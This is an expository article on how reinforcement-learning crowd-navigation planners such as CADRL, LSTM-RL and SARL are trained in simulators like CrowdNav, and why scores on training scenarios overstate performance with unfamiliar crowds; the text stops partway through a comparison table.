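# Testing Reinforcement-Learning Navigation Planners on Crowds They Were Not Trained On

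## How crowd-navigation planners are trained and scored

Crowd navigation is the task of moving a robot to a destination through people who are walking to their own destinations. Delivery robots do this on pavements, and service robots do it in hospitals, airports and shopping centres. A planner is the program that chooses the robot's next movement, and it must do so several times a second with incomplete information. It can measure a person's position and speed but not where they want to go, and they may change course in response to the robot.

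Early planners treated people as obstacles that stand still or keep their current speed and direction. Others predicted everyone's path and then looked for a gap. In a dense crowd, the predicted paths cover most of the floor and leave no gap, so the robot stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A planner can avoid it by planning jointly for the robot and everyone nearby, since people make room for one another, but this requires heavy computation and a guess at each person's goal. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) proposed doing the heavy computation beforehand. Their program uses reinforcement learning, trying movements in simulated encounters and receiving numerical rewards. What it learns is stored in a neural network that a robot can consult within milliseconds.

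### One training episode

In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018; a different Chen and Liu) released CrowdNav, a simulator that later work has reused widely. In each episode, or run, the robot tries to get from a starting point to a goal while simulated people cross its path. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, touches someone or runs out of time after 30 simulated seconds. The simulation advances in quarter-second steps.

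The simulation represents people and the robot as discs on a flat floor. At each step the planner receives every person's position, velocity and radius, along with the robot's own state, goal and preferred speed. It does not receive other people's goals or preferred speeds. The program then converts the scene to coordinates with the robot at the origin and its goal along one axis, so that encounters differing only in compass direction give the network the same input. All these values are exact in the simulation, whereas a real robot has to estimate them from cameras and laser scanners.

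The planner then picks one of 80 movements, each combining one of five speeds with one of 16 headings. The simulated robot can move in any direction and change velocity instantly, which few wheeled robots can do.

Next comes the reward:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{on a collision } (d_t < 0) \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.2 - d_t) & \text{on a close pass } (0 \le d_t < 0.2) \\ 1 & \text{on arrival at the goal} \\ 0 & \text{in any other step} \end{cases}$$

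Here $d_t$ is the smallest gap in metres between the robot's edge and any person's edge during the step, and a negative gap means that the robot's disc overlaps a person's. The penalty for passing somebody is zero at 20 cm, 0.05 at 10 cm, and 0.1 just short of contact. The collision penalty is smaller than the reward of 1 for arriving, but a collision also ends the episode, so the robot loses the chance to earn that reward.

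The second line varies from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues (2016) print it as $-0.1 - d_t/2$, which is presumably a misprint, because it would penalize a gap of 19 cm more than a gap of 1 cm. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2023) use $d_t - 0.2$ instead in *Robot Crowd Navigation in Dynamic Environment with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and also reward the robot for any progress towards the goal.

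The CrowdNav formula has no term for the time that other people lose. Chen and colleagues (2016) did include one in their planner. They subtracted 0.1 from the training value if one agent arrived with less than a second of delay while the other lost more than two seconds. They call this change crucial because without it, an agent would often drive straight at its goal and leave the other to yield.

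Because the reward for arriving comes only at the end, the planner needs some way to judge a scene halfway through. A value network does this. It takes in the current scene $s_t$ and returns an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. For a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s the discount in CrowdNav works out at a factor of 0.9 per second, so arriving after 10 seconds is worth about 0.35 and arriving after 12 about 0.28. That is all that makes the robot hurry. The planner's rule is

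$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; R(s_t, a) + \gamma^{\Delta t \, v_{\text{pref}}} \, V(s_{t+\Delta t})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\Delta t$ the length of a step and $v_{\text{pref}}$ the preferred speed. In words, it goes through the 80 movements, works out the scene that each would lead to a quarter of a second later, and takes the movement with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value.

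The planner learns by correcting $V$. The program stores every step in memory as the scene, the movement, the reward and the next scene. It repeatedly draws a random batch of 100 stored steps and compares the network's estimate for each scene with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next scene. It then reduces the difference by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. To gather varied experience, the planner moves at random on half of its steps at first and on one in ten after 5,000 episodes. Training runs for 10,000 episodes and took Chen and colleagues (2018) about ten hours on a desktop processor.

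A network with no prior training learns very little this way. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) reports that such agents wander and almost never reach a goal, so they almost never receive a positive reward. Trainers therefore begin with imitation. In CrowdNav, the network first trains on 3,000 episodes in which ORCA, a hand-written rule, steers the robot.

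The simulated crowd influences the planner in several ways. The demonstrations show a robot getting through that crowd, and the stored experience also comes from it. The planner also relies on the crowd when choosing a movement during training, because it reads the true next scene from the simulator. On a real robot, it has to use a prediction of where people will be a moment later.

Not every planner uses a value network this way. Everett and colleagues' planner directly outputs a probability for each of 11 movements, without looking ahead to the next scene. Zhou and colleagues train theirs on a fixed set of recorded simulator runs, with no further trial and error. ORCA steers both the robot and the pedestrians in those runs.

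### Two models of how people walk

The simulated people need a rule of their own, and most of this literature takes one of two.

ORCA, short for Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, works with velocities. For each person it rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision within a set time, and picks what is nearest to the velocity that the person would like. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write this as

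$$\mathbf{v}'_i = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v} \in V_i} \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}^d_i \rVert$$

where $V_i$ is the set of velocities still open to person $i$ and $\mathbf{v}^d_i$ is the preferred one, in their study full speed towards the goal. The word "reciprocal" carries the assumption about people. Each agent makes only its share of the swerve and relies on the other to make the rest. Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, note that ORCA guarantees freedom from collision wherever that is mathematically possible, on condition that all agents follow the same rule. Somebody reading a phone does not follow it.

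The social force model is older, from 1995, and comes from physics. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe a walker as a particle under several pushes and pulls that add up:

$$\vec{F}_\alpha = \frac{v^0_\alpha \vec{e}_\alpha - \vec{v}_\alpha}{\tau_\alpha} + \sum_\beta \vec{F}_{\alpha\beta} + \sum_B \vec{F}_{\alpha B} + \sum_i \vec{F}_{\alpha i}$$

The first term draws walker $\alpha$ back to the desired speed $v^0_\alpha$ in the desired direction $\vec{e}_\alpha$, within a relaxation time $\tau_\alpha$ of about half a second. Desired speeds average 1.34 m/s. The sums that follow are repulsion from other people, repulsion from walls, and attraction to things like friends or shop windows. Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance, and anything outside the walker's field of view is given half weight. The "forces" represent a person's motivation to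 speed up, slow down or turn, rather than physical forces.

The model assumes that people react more or less automatically. Helbing and Molnár restrict it to simple, standard situations, where walkers have learned the best response from experience, and leave new or complex situations to models of decision-making. Meeting a robot in a corridor may well be a new situation. Their evidence for the model also comes from crowd-level patterns. Simulated walkers form lanes on a busy walkway, and two opposing groups take turns at a narrow door, as real ones do. A model can reproduce these patterns and still mispredict how one person responds to a robot.

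According to Van Der Meer and colleagues, pedestrians simulated with velocity-based models such as ORCA favour efficient paths, while those simulated with force-based models tend to put avoidance first, which leads to detours.

### The circle crossing

In the standard CrowdNav scenario, which has no walls or doors, five ORCA pedestrians start at random points on a circle of 4 m radius and walk to the opposite side. Small random shifts in the starting points and goals make each run different, and Chen and colleagues (2018) also randomized the ORCA parameters to vary how the pedestrians behave. The same scenario was used for training and testing.

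The average density is easy to work out:

$$\rho = \frac{5}{\pi \cdot 4^2} = \frac{5}{16\pi} \approx 0.1 \text{ people per square metre}$$

That leaves each person about 10 square metres, or 0.1 people per square metre. This average understates the difficulty a little, because everyone's straight-line path passes near the centre. When all five people are within 2 m of the centre, the density there briefly reaches 0.4. The crowd is still thin compared with those in other studies. Helbing and Molnár counted walking lanes at 0.3 people per square metre, and the hardest random test by Everett and colleagues put eight agents in a 4 by 4 m square, a density of 0.5.

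### CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL

Much of the evidence on crowd-navigation planners rests on these three, all published between 2016 and 2018.

CADRL (Chen et al., 2016) learns a value network for encounters between two agents that both run the same network. When more people are nearby, it scores each candidate movement against each neighbour separately and picks the movement whose lowest score is highest.

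LSTM-RL comes from Everett and colleagues and uses a long short-term memory, a network that condenses a sequence of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. It processes the neighbours one at a time, from farthest to nearest, so that the nearest person affects the result last.

SARL (Chen et al., 2018) gives each person a learned attention weight and uses these weights to summarize the crowd. A nearby person who is walking away can then count for less than a more distant person on a collision course.

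A variant of SARL, LM-SARL, adds a small map of each person's neighbours. The name LSTM-RL refers to two programs. The original was trained among two to ten agents, some running the planner itself, some standing still and some ignoring everyone else. Chen and colleagues (2018) rebuilt it for their comparison using the same value-based planning as SARL, so a result for one version may not hold for the other.

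Researchers still use these older planners. Van Der Meer and colleagues retrained all three for their comparison, and *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses CADRL as the expert whose behaviour a new planner learns to copy.

### What the scores count

After training, the planner runs through a batch of test episodes (500 in CrowdNav) without further learning. Each episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, touches a person, or runs out of time. The shares of episodes that end in these three ways are, respectively, the success rate, the collision rate, and the time-out rate, which add up to one.

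A single failure rate combines collisions with cases where the robot gets stuck. In the eight-agent tests by Everett and colleagues, an improved version of CADRL failed in 15.2% of cases and their own planner, at an early stage of its training, failed in 7.8%. But the improved CADRL mostly got stuck and collided in only 1.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% for their planner. Which planner is preferable depends on whether stalling or hitting a pedestrian is worse. The collision rate is also crude, because it counts every overlap of two discs equally, regardless of speed or who ran into whom.

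Time to goal is the average duration of a run, normally over successful episodes only. A planner that fails in the difficult cases can therefore get a better average, because only the easier cases are counted. Everett and colleagues compared times only on cases that every planner completed, and acknowledged that this can be unfair to the planner with fewer failures. They also reported extra time, which is the duration minus the time a straight walk at preferred speed would take. Chen and colleagues (2016) had averaged extra time over all agents, so an agent that pushed the others aside worsened the score by delaying them. The CrowdNav figure covers only the robot.

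The discomfort distance is 0.2 m, measured edge to edge. Studies report the share of time the robot spends closer than this to anyone, and Sigal and colleagues add the average closest approach. They trace the measure to proxemics, the study of personal space. But the reward formula also penalizes the robot for coming closer than 0.2 m, so the score largely measures how well the planner learned the penalty its designers set.

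### The invisible robot

Chen and colleagues (2018) ran their comparison in two settings. In the visible-robot setting, the simulated people treat the robot as another walker and avoid it. In the invisible-robot setting, they avoid one another but ignore the robot, and the researchers also dropped the penalty for close passes.

| Planner | Success, invisible | Collision, invisible | Success, visible | Collision, visible | Share of time under 0.2 m, visible |
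|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CADRL | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-RL | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| SARL | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LM-SARL | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The ORCA row shows the effect of assuming reciprocity. The robot almost never fails when the people around it also run ORCA and can see it. When they don't respond to it, the robot still makes only its own share of each swerve and hits somebody in more than half of the episodes.

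Trainers have several reasons to make the robot invisible. Chen and colleagues (2018) wanted to test cleanly whether a planner can anticipate a crowd, and a robot that cannot influence people has to anticipate them. Invisibility also makes comparisons between planners more controlled, because the people in a given test case walk exactly the same paths whichever planner is driving. It also avoids the trouble with CADRL's training, since a robot that people never yield to cannot learn to barge through and let them get out of the way.

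Training with an invisible robot is less realistic, and Chen and colleagues (2018) themselves describe the visible setting as closer to actual use, where robot and people affect each other. A planner trained only as an invisible robot never encounters people who step aside for it, so it may keep taking long detours around people who would have made room.

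## What a score on training scenarios can and cannot show

With the invisible robot, SARL's success rate over 500 test episodes was 1.00 to two decimal places. Those episodes used the same circle crossing as its 10,000 training episodes. How much such a score shows depends on how the test crowds differed from the training crowds. Research on generalisation in reinforcement learning has a fairly exact way to describe that difference.

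### The crowd as context

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, something that varies from one episode to the next but stays fixed within an episode. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

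$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S, A, O, R, T, C, \varphi, p(s_0 \mid c), p(c)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $R$ the reward and $T$ the rule for the next state. $O$ is the set of observations, and $\varphi$ maps each state to what the agent observes. $C$ is the set of contexts, $p(c)$ is the probability of context $c$, and $p(s_0 \mid c)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$ in that context.

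In a video game, the context is usually the random seed from which the program builds a level. In crowd navigation, the context is the number of people, their starting points and goals, their preferred walking speeds, and the pedestrian model that moves them. The survey covers only single learning agents, but it notes that other agents can be treated as part of $T$, as a crowd simulator does with its pedestrians. ORCA and social-force pedestrians react differently to the same swerve, so each model gives a different $T$.

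The planner cannot observe the pedestrian model, just as it cannot observe people's goals. It can only learn what the training crowds had in common.

A scenario generator is a choice of $p(c)$. In the standard CrowdNav scenario, the starting points and ORCA parameters vary between episodes, but every episode uses the same circle and simulates the crowd with ORCA.

### The generalisation gap

Let $J(\pi, C')$ be the average score of planner $\pi$ over the contexts in a set $C'$. The score can be reward or simply the success rate. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

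$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

A planner that succeeds in 98% of training crowds and 80% of test crowds has a gap of 18 percentage points.

A small gap between training and test scores does not by itself show that a planner works well in new crowds. A robot that never moves fails in every crowd and has a gap of zero. If the training and test contexts are identical, the gap is zero whatever the planner has learned. If the test set is easier or harder than the training set, the gap reflects that difference as well as the planner's weaknesses.

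A study of robot navigation without people clearly illustrates that last problem. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot with a laser scanner on maps from four generators. One scatters obstacles sparsely, one builds mazes, another builds irregular networks of passages, and the last assembles tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. They tested each policy on 1,000 new maps per generator and repeated the training three times. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation between training runs in the last column.

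| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 ± 1.4 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 ± 3.5 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 ± 3.3 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 ± 2.2 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 ± 1.1 |

The policy trained on mazes succeeds in 75.1% of new mazes and 84.6% of sparse maps, a gap of minus 9.5 points. Sparse maps are easy, so this gap does not show that the policy generalises well. The policy trained on sparse maps succeeds in 99.5% of them, about 15 points more than the maze policy.

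Kirk and colleagues recommend judging mainly by test performance. They suggest using the gap between training and test scores only to break ties, or for users who care more about avoiding surprises than about the highest average score.

A score also needs a baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes the score of an agent that moves at random on the same levels. His experiments use ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, heist, trained agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, while the random agent averaged 3.15. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the random agent's 3.54 there, but did not change the score on new levels. Anyone watching only the training levels would have seen good progress. A crowd planner needs a similar baseline, perhaps a robot that drives straight at its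 goal, since it will sometimes get through a thin crowd by luck.

### Four degrees of reuse

A test can reuse more or less of what the planner trained on.

| What the tester changes | Example in CrowdNav | What stays the same | What a test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rerun stored training crossings | Everything | Software faults; whether training worked at all |
| Random draws | New starting points on the same circle | Layout, parameter ranges, pedestrian model | Memorising of particular episodes |
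| Parameter values | Ten people in place of five | Pedestrian model | Dependence on density, speed and so on |
| Pedestrian model | Social force model in place of ORCA | Layout and density, if the tester keeps them | Dependence on how simulated people react |

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of test on new parameter values: interpolation, where all the values lie within the training range, and extrapolation, where all lie outside it. A planner trained with four, five, seven and eight people interpolates when it meets six and extrapolates when it meets twelve.

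When scenarios vary in several parameters, there is an intermediate case that Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which a test scenario combines values that appeared only separately in training. For example, training may have included fast walkers in thin crowds and slow walkers in dense crowds, but never fast walkers in dense crowds.

An agent's performance can drop even when test scenarios go only modestly beyond those it trained on. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes an agent that trained on many random variations of 2×2 mazes and performed considerably worse in 3×3 mazes. A second agent, trained on a curriculum of other tasks, did worse than the first in 2×2 mazes, but its performance dropped much less in 3×3 mazes. A test using only 2×2 mazes would have favoured the first agent and missed its larger drop in the harder mazes.

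Pedestrian models are unordered categories, so a tester can't interpolate between ORCA and the social force model in the usual sense. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to a new category as the hardest case and see no reason to expect standard methods to get it right. Their ranking is a rule of thumb, since ORCA pedestrians with extreme settings could plausibly differ more from ordinary ORCA pedestrians than some social-force pedestrians do.

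### Memorising and how to prevent it

Much of the early work on generalisation concerned agents that memorise. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A random seed determines each level, so the researchers could limit training to a fixed number of levels and test on new levels from the same generator.

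After training on 100 levels, the basic network solved 99.45% of the training levels and 66.79% of new ones. With 1,000 levels, the figures were 95.7% and 72.51%, and with 16,000 they were 89.24% and 87.58%. When every episode used a new level, the scores were nearly equal, at 90.87% and 90.04%. In random mazes, the gap was still more than five points with 32,000 training levels and disappeared at 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the experiment to a larger set of games and found that closing the gap can take as many as 10,000 levels.

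These counts don't carry over to crowd planners. CoinRun agents learn from images, which contain plenty of incidental detail to memorise, while a CrowdNav planner receives a short list of numbers per person. But the experiments do support an obvious defence of the usual tests. CrowdNav generates a new crossing for every training episode, so its planner, like the CoinRun agents with unlimited levels, has no fixed set of episodes to memorise. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes random generation as an effective way to make agents generalise over a distribution of levels and not merely fit those they have seen.

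The defence against the charge of memorising is sound for planners that get a new crowd in each episode, and a test on fresh draws will usually confirm that they haven't memorised. The defence doesn't cover the planner from Zhou and colleagues, which was trained on a fixed set of recorded runs and could have memorised them.

Kirk and colleagues think such a test checks only that kind of generalisation. They still want it to be the standard way of evaluating reinforcement learning, because researchers used to test agents in the same environment they were trained in.

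### What fresh draws leave untested

New scenarios drawn from the training generator share all its assumptions. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes intrinsic error, which resembles ordinary overfitting to a limited sample, from external error, which resembles the error that arises when a learned program moves to a different domain. Drawing more scenarios reduces intrinsic error but can't reveal external error, because the planner is still being tested in its training domain.

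Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents to play simple video games, with a new generated level for every episode. They wrote the level generators after studying human-designed levels, then tested the agents on both new generated levels and human-designed ones. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, their best agent won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty and none of the human-designed ones. The generator was meant to imitate the human-designed levels, much as a pedestrian model is meant to imitate people.

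Solarfox, another of their games, gave the opposite result. The agent scored 63% to 67% of the maximum on generated levels and 45% to 76% on the five human-designed levels. This comes from a single training run, so the evidence is weak, but it shows that an agent does not always become dependent on the generator it trained with. Justesen and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends heavily on the generator's design.

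The robot with the laser scanner shows the same dependence with larger samples. Its policy trained on sparse maps succeeds in 99.5% of runs on new maps from the same generator, but in only 3.3% of runs in mazes, crashing in the other 96.7%. Training on all four generators raised the average success rate to 91.5%, with almost no loss on any of them. But this average again comes from new maps made by the training generators, so it doesn't show how the policy would do on maps from a fifth generator. Researchers have also measured large drops in crowd-navigation performance when the simulated people change.

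An experiment in *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how this happens. An agent had to reach the centre of a small cross-shaped grid. Each of four training tasks had its own starting point and background colour, so the colour predicted the correct move along the best routes. An ordinary agent learned to rely on colour and did badly on new colours. Another agent began each episode with a period of pure exploration, so it met every colour in many positions, where colour no longer predicted the correct move. This agent coped with colours it had never seen.

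Exploration can't teach a crowd planner trained with a single pedestrian model that the regularities in the pedestrians' behaviour belong to the simulator. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could have led to it during training. ORCA pedestrians make room for a visible robot according to ORCA's rule in every reachable state, and never make room for an invisible one. Nothing the robot does will make an ORCA pedestrian stop halfway to read a message.

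Training can make matters worse by leading a policy to exploit a simulator's errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators in which a neural network, fitted to recordings of a walking robot, predicts what the robot will do next. The recordings contained no falls. Policies trained in the single-network simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there. Under actual physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes, because reinforcement learning had steered them into situations where the network's errors worked in their favour.

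Hand-written pedestrians have different and probably less extreme errors, but the incentive is the same. If simulated people always step aside for a robot that pushes in, the planner earns reward for pushing in, and the test crowd will step aside too.

### No failures in 500 episodes

Suppose that a planner completes 500 fresh draws without a failure. If its true failure rate on that generator is $p$, the chance of 500 clean runs is $(1-p)^{500}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

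$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

The test result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or one failure in 167 episodes. For $n$ runs without a failure, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

Published tables often support only a weaker bound on the failure rate because they round the success rate. A success rate printed as 1.00 after 500 episodes could mean zero, one or two failures, since 498 successes give 0.996, which rounds to 1.00. With two failures, the upper bound is about 1.25%.

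The calculation assumes that scenarios are drawn independently from one generator and that the planner doesn't change. Rerunning the same 500 crossings adds no information, because CrowdNav's trained planner and its ORCA pedestrians will repeat their movements exactly. Enough new draws can make the bound as tight as the tester wants, but it still applies only to that generator.

### When the robot meets a second crowd

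Suppose that 95% of a robot's encounters in use are with people like those in its simulator, and that it fails in 1% of them. The other 5% are with people who behave differently, say children running or groups that stop without warning, and there it fails in 20%. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 0.95\% + 1.00\% = 1.95\%$$

A test on the familiar crowd alone gives a failure rate of 1%, however long it runs. The true rate is almost twice that, and slightly more than half of all failures happen in the 5% of encounters that involve unfamiliar crowds.

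Five hundred runs without a failure on the familiar crowd put the failure rate there below 0.6%, with 95% confidence, but they put no limit on the failure rate with unfamiliar crowds. If 5% of encounters are unfamiliar and the robot fails in all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as $0.95 \times 0.6\% + 5\% \approx 5.6\%$. Millions more failure-free crossings with the familiar crowd would lower that bound only to 5%.

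Testing on the right mixture solves part of the problem. Among 500 encounters drawn at random from actual use, about 25 would involve the unfamiliar crowd, and the planner would be expected to fail in about five of those and five of the others. The average would be roughly right, but the tester would need to report the two crowds separately to show where the robot fails. The average would also become inaccurate when the mixture changed. Outside a school at closing time, the unfamiliar share might rise to 20%, and the same planner would then fail in 4.8% of encounters.

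These percentages are invented to show the arithmetic. In practice, the developer may not know the failure rate in the second crowd or how often the robot will meet it.

### Choosing planners by their test scores

Training produces a series of networks, called checkpoints, and developers normally keep the one that scores best. If they choose it by its scores on the test episodes and then report those scores, the result is too favourable.

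If 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 2%, each will fail about ten times on average in 500 episodes. If their results are independent, the one with the fewest failures will have between four and five on average, for a reported failure rate of about 0.9%, even though it is no better than the rest. Results on shared test episodes are usually correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

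Choosing a checkpoint using separate validation episodes is a partial remedy. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that estimates from training runs could miss a policy's true performance, whereas estimates from validation episodes followed it closely, including sudden drops during training. But choosing the checkpoint biases its validation score, so the developer needs further episodes that played no part in the choice to report a score without that bias.

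Testing on new circle crossings removes this lucky-draw bias, but a subtler bias remains. If the designers adjust the reward, the network or the discomfort distance until the planner does well on circle crossings, they fit the whole design to that scenario, and the planner will score just as well on any number of new crossings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents can overfit to map layouts, traffic patterns and even simulator bugs. It advises using different distributions for training, validation and final testing, and holding out whole scenarios as well as random seeds.

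Reports also need to make clear which policy a score describes. Keshari examined the released code of twelve ProcGen projects and found that six report test scores as a running average taken during training. Such an average covers several versions of the network, so it isn't the score of any one of them. He also found that scores can depend heavily on how the agent picks an action. In the game miner, agents that sampled their moves from the network's probabilities averaged 5.93 on new levels. When the same networks always made their most probable move, they averaged 0.60, below the 1.17 of an agent that moved at random. After training, CrowdNav's value-based planners always take the movement they rate highest. Planners that output probabilities, like that of Everett and colleagues, can use either rule, so testers need to state which one they used and use the same one on the robot.

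### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same code and settings produce different networks, because the starting weights and random episodes differ. The 0.6% bound applies only to the network that was tested. That is fine if the same network will steer the robot, but a retrained version needs a new test.

Claims about a method need several training runs. In the map experiments, the maze policies had a mean success rate of 66.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between the three runs. Each run's mean covered 4,000 test maps, so chance in the choice of maps would account for only about 0.7 points. Testing each network on ten times as many maps would therefore hardly make the comparison between methods more certain. The researchers would have to train more networks, which takes far more computation. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread itself.

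This is easy to forget when each planner has thousands of test episodes. Keshari tests every network on three sets of levels but doesn't count these as three independent results, since all three come from the same weights.

### Good uses of a training-scenario test

Tests on training scenarios are easy to run and repeat, which makes them good for finding faults. If someone had coded the misprinted reward formula from Chen and colleagues (2016), which penalizes wider passes more heavily than narrow ones, the success rate might well have looked normal, but a plot of close passes in ordinary training crossings could still have exposed the mistake. A programmer can also change one line of code, rerun an identical episode, and see whether the collision disappears.

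Scores on training scenarios can also rule planners out. The policy trained on mazes failed in a quarter of new mazes from its own generator, so a developer who needs a robot for mazes can reject it without testing it elsewhere. A poor score justifies rejection only if the training scenarios are a fair test of what the robot will have to do. ORCA's high collision rate in the invisible-robot setting is a good reason not to rely on it among people who aren't looking, but a weaker reason to reject it for a quiet corridor where everyone can see the robot coming.

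A high score on fresh draws is strong evidence that a planner will perform well in use if the generator covers the conditions of use. CoinRun's generator defines the whole game, so it covers every condition. Coverage can also be fairly close to complete for a closed warehouse where every other moving thing is a robot running ORCA, and the number and speeds of those robots are known. For a pavement or a hospital corridor, the developer would need measurements of the people there to show that the simulated crowds resemble them.

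## What published planners have been tested on

Chen and colleagues (2018) trained and tested SARL on the same circle crossing. Finding out how common that is would require checking many papers for the crowds used to train and test each planner. A recent review covers 85 papers on robots among people and addresses related questions.

### The 2025 review

For *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) searched the engineering library IEEE Xplore for papers published between January 2020 and July 2025 that mention "social robot navigation" or "social navigation". They found 130. Two reviewers screened each paper, and the team kept the 85 that were mainly about navigation and proposed a navigation algorithm. The review lists two groups of excluded papers, one of 8 and one of 44, which would leave 78 rather than 85. The itemised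 reasons for the larger group add up to only 38, which would leave 84, so the 44 is probably an error. A few other counts are off by one or two and are best treated as approximate.

Of the 85 papers, 53 compared the new planner numerically with somebody else's, and 17 gave figures only for their own planner. The other 15 gave no figures on navigation, though some surveyed people.

The papers used 33 metrics in total, most commonly success, time to goal, collisions and path length. *Challenges & Opportunities in Benchmarking Social Robot Navigation* (Manso, 2025), a talk by one of the reviewers, reports that an average paper used about three metrics, of which fewer than one concerned social behaviour, such as the distance kept from people. About half of the papers that used metrics gave no reason for their choice. Only one of the 33 metrics concerns the effect on pedestrians' own walks. It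 measures how far they turn away from the direct line to their goals, and no metric measures the time they lose.

Papers compared their planner with 1.46 others on average, usually ORCA, the social force model, CADRL, SARL, LSTM-RL or the dynamic window approach. The dynamic window approach is a hand-written planner that chooses from the speeds and turning rates a robot can reach in the next moment. Manso considers comparisons with it and ORCA unfair because neither was designed for social navigation.

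Sixteen papers surveyed people on the spot about the robot's behaviour. Only six of these included a rival planner, so the other ten can report that people liked the robot, but not whether they would have preferred another planner.

In 26 of the 53 comparisons in the review, the authors claimed that their planner performed better than the others, and 22 of those claims rested on at most two metrics or at most two rival planners. Three claims did not follow from the evidence. Another 14 papers claimed an advantage on some metrics or in some scenarios. Outperforming rivals on eight metrics is harder than on two, so a claim of overall superiority may partly reflect a narrow comparison.

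These counts include hand-written planners as well as learned ones. The reviewers did not record whether the test crowds came from the training generator, so a paper could compare ten planners on ten metrics and still run every episode on the crossing used in training.

### Four planners compared

Sigal and colleagues report that many leading reinforcement-learning planners were never tested outside their training environments. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, similarly criticize the testing of planners that follow a person through a crowd. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, add that most tests use sparse crowds. All three groups know the literature well, but each was also presenting a remedy, which gave it a reason to stress the problem.

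Zhang and colleagues support their complaint with a table of ten earlier planners. It lists 0.10 people per square metre as the densest test for six of them, and shows only three as tested at higher densities than in training. Two of the entries are questionable. Everett and colleagues' planner is listed at 0.10, although their hardest random test had a density of 0.5. Sigal and colleagues' planner is listed as tested at the standard CrowdNav density, but their abstract describes test environments that were larger and more crowded than those used in training.

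The table below gives more detail on four planners. The fourth paper from the last few years is *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025); the planner from Zhou and colleagues is included as an older example. The papers were chosen by hand, not through a systematic search, and are not representative. The selection favours papers on unfamiliar crowds, and two of the four share authors. The table can therefore show examples of testing practices, but not how common they are.

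| Planner | Training crowd | Test crowds | Pedestrian model | Test episodes | Training runs | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 people crossing a circle, or 9 crossing a circle or a square | Same | ORCA in both | 500 | Not stated | Random draws |
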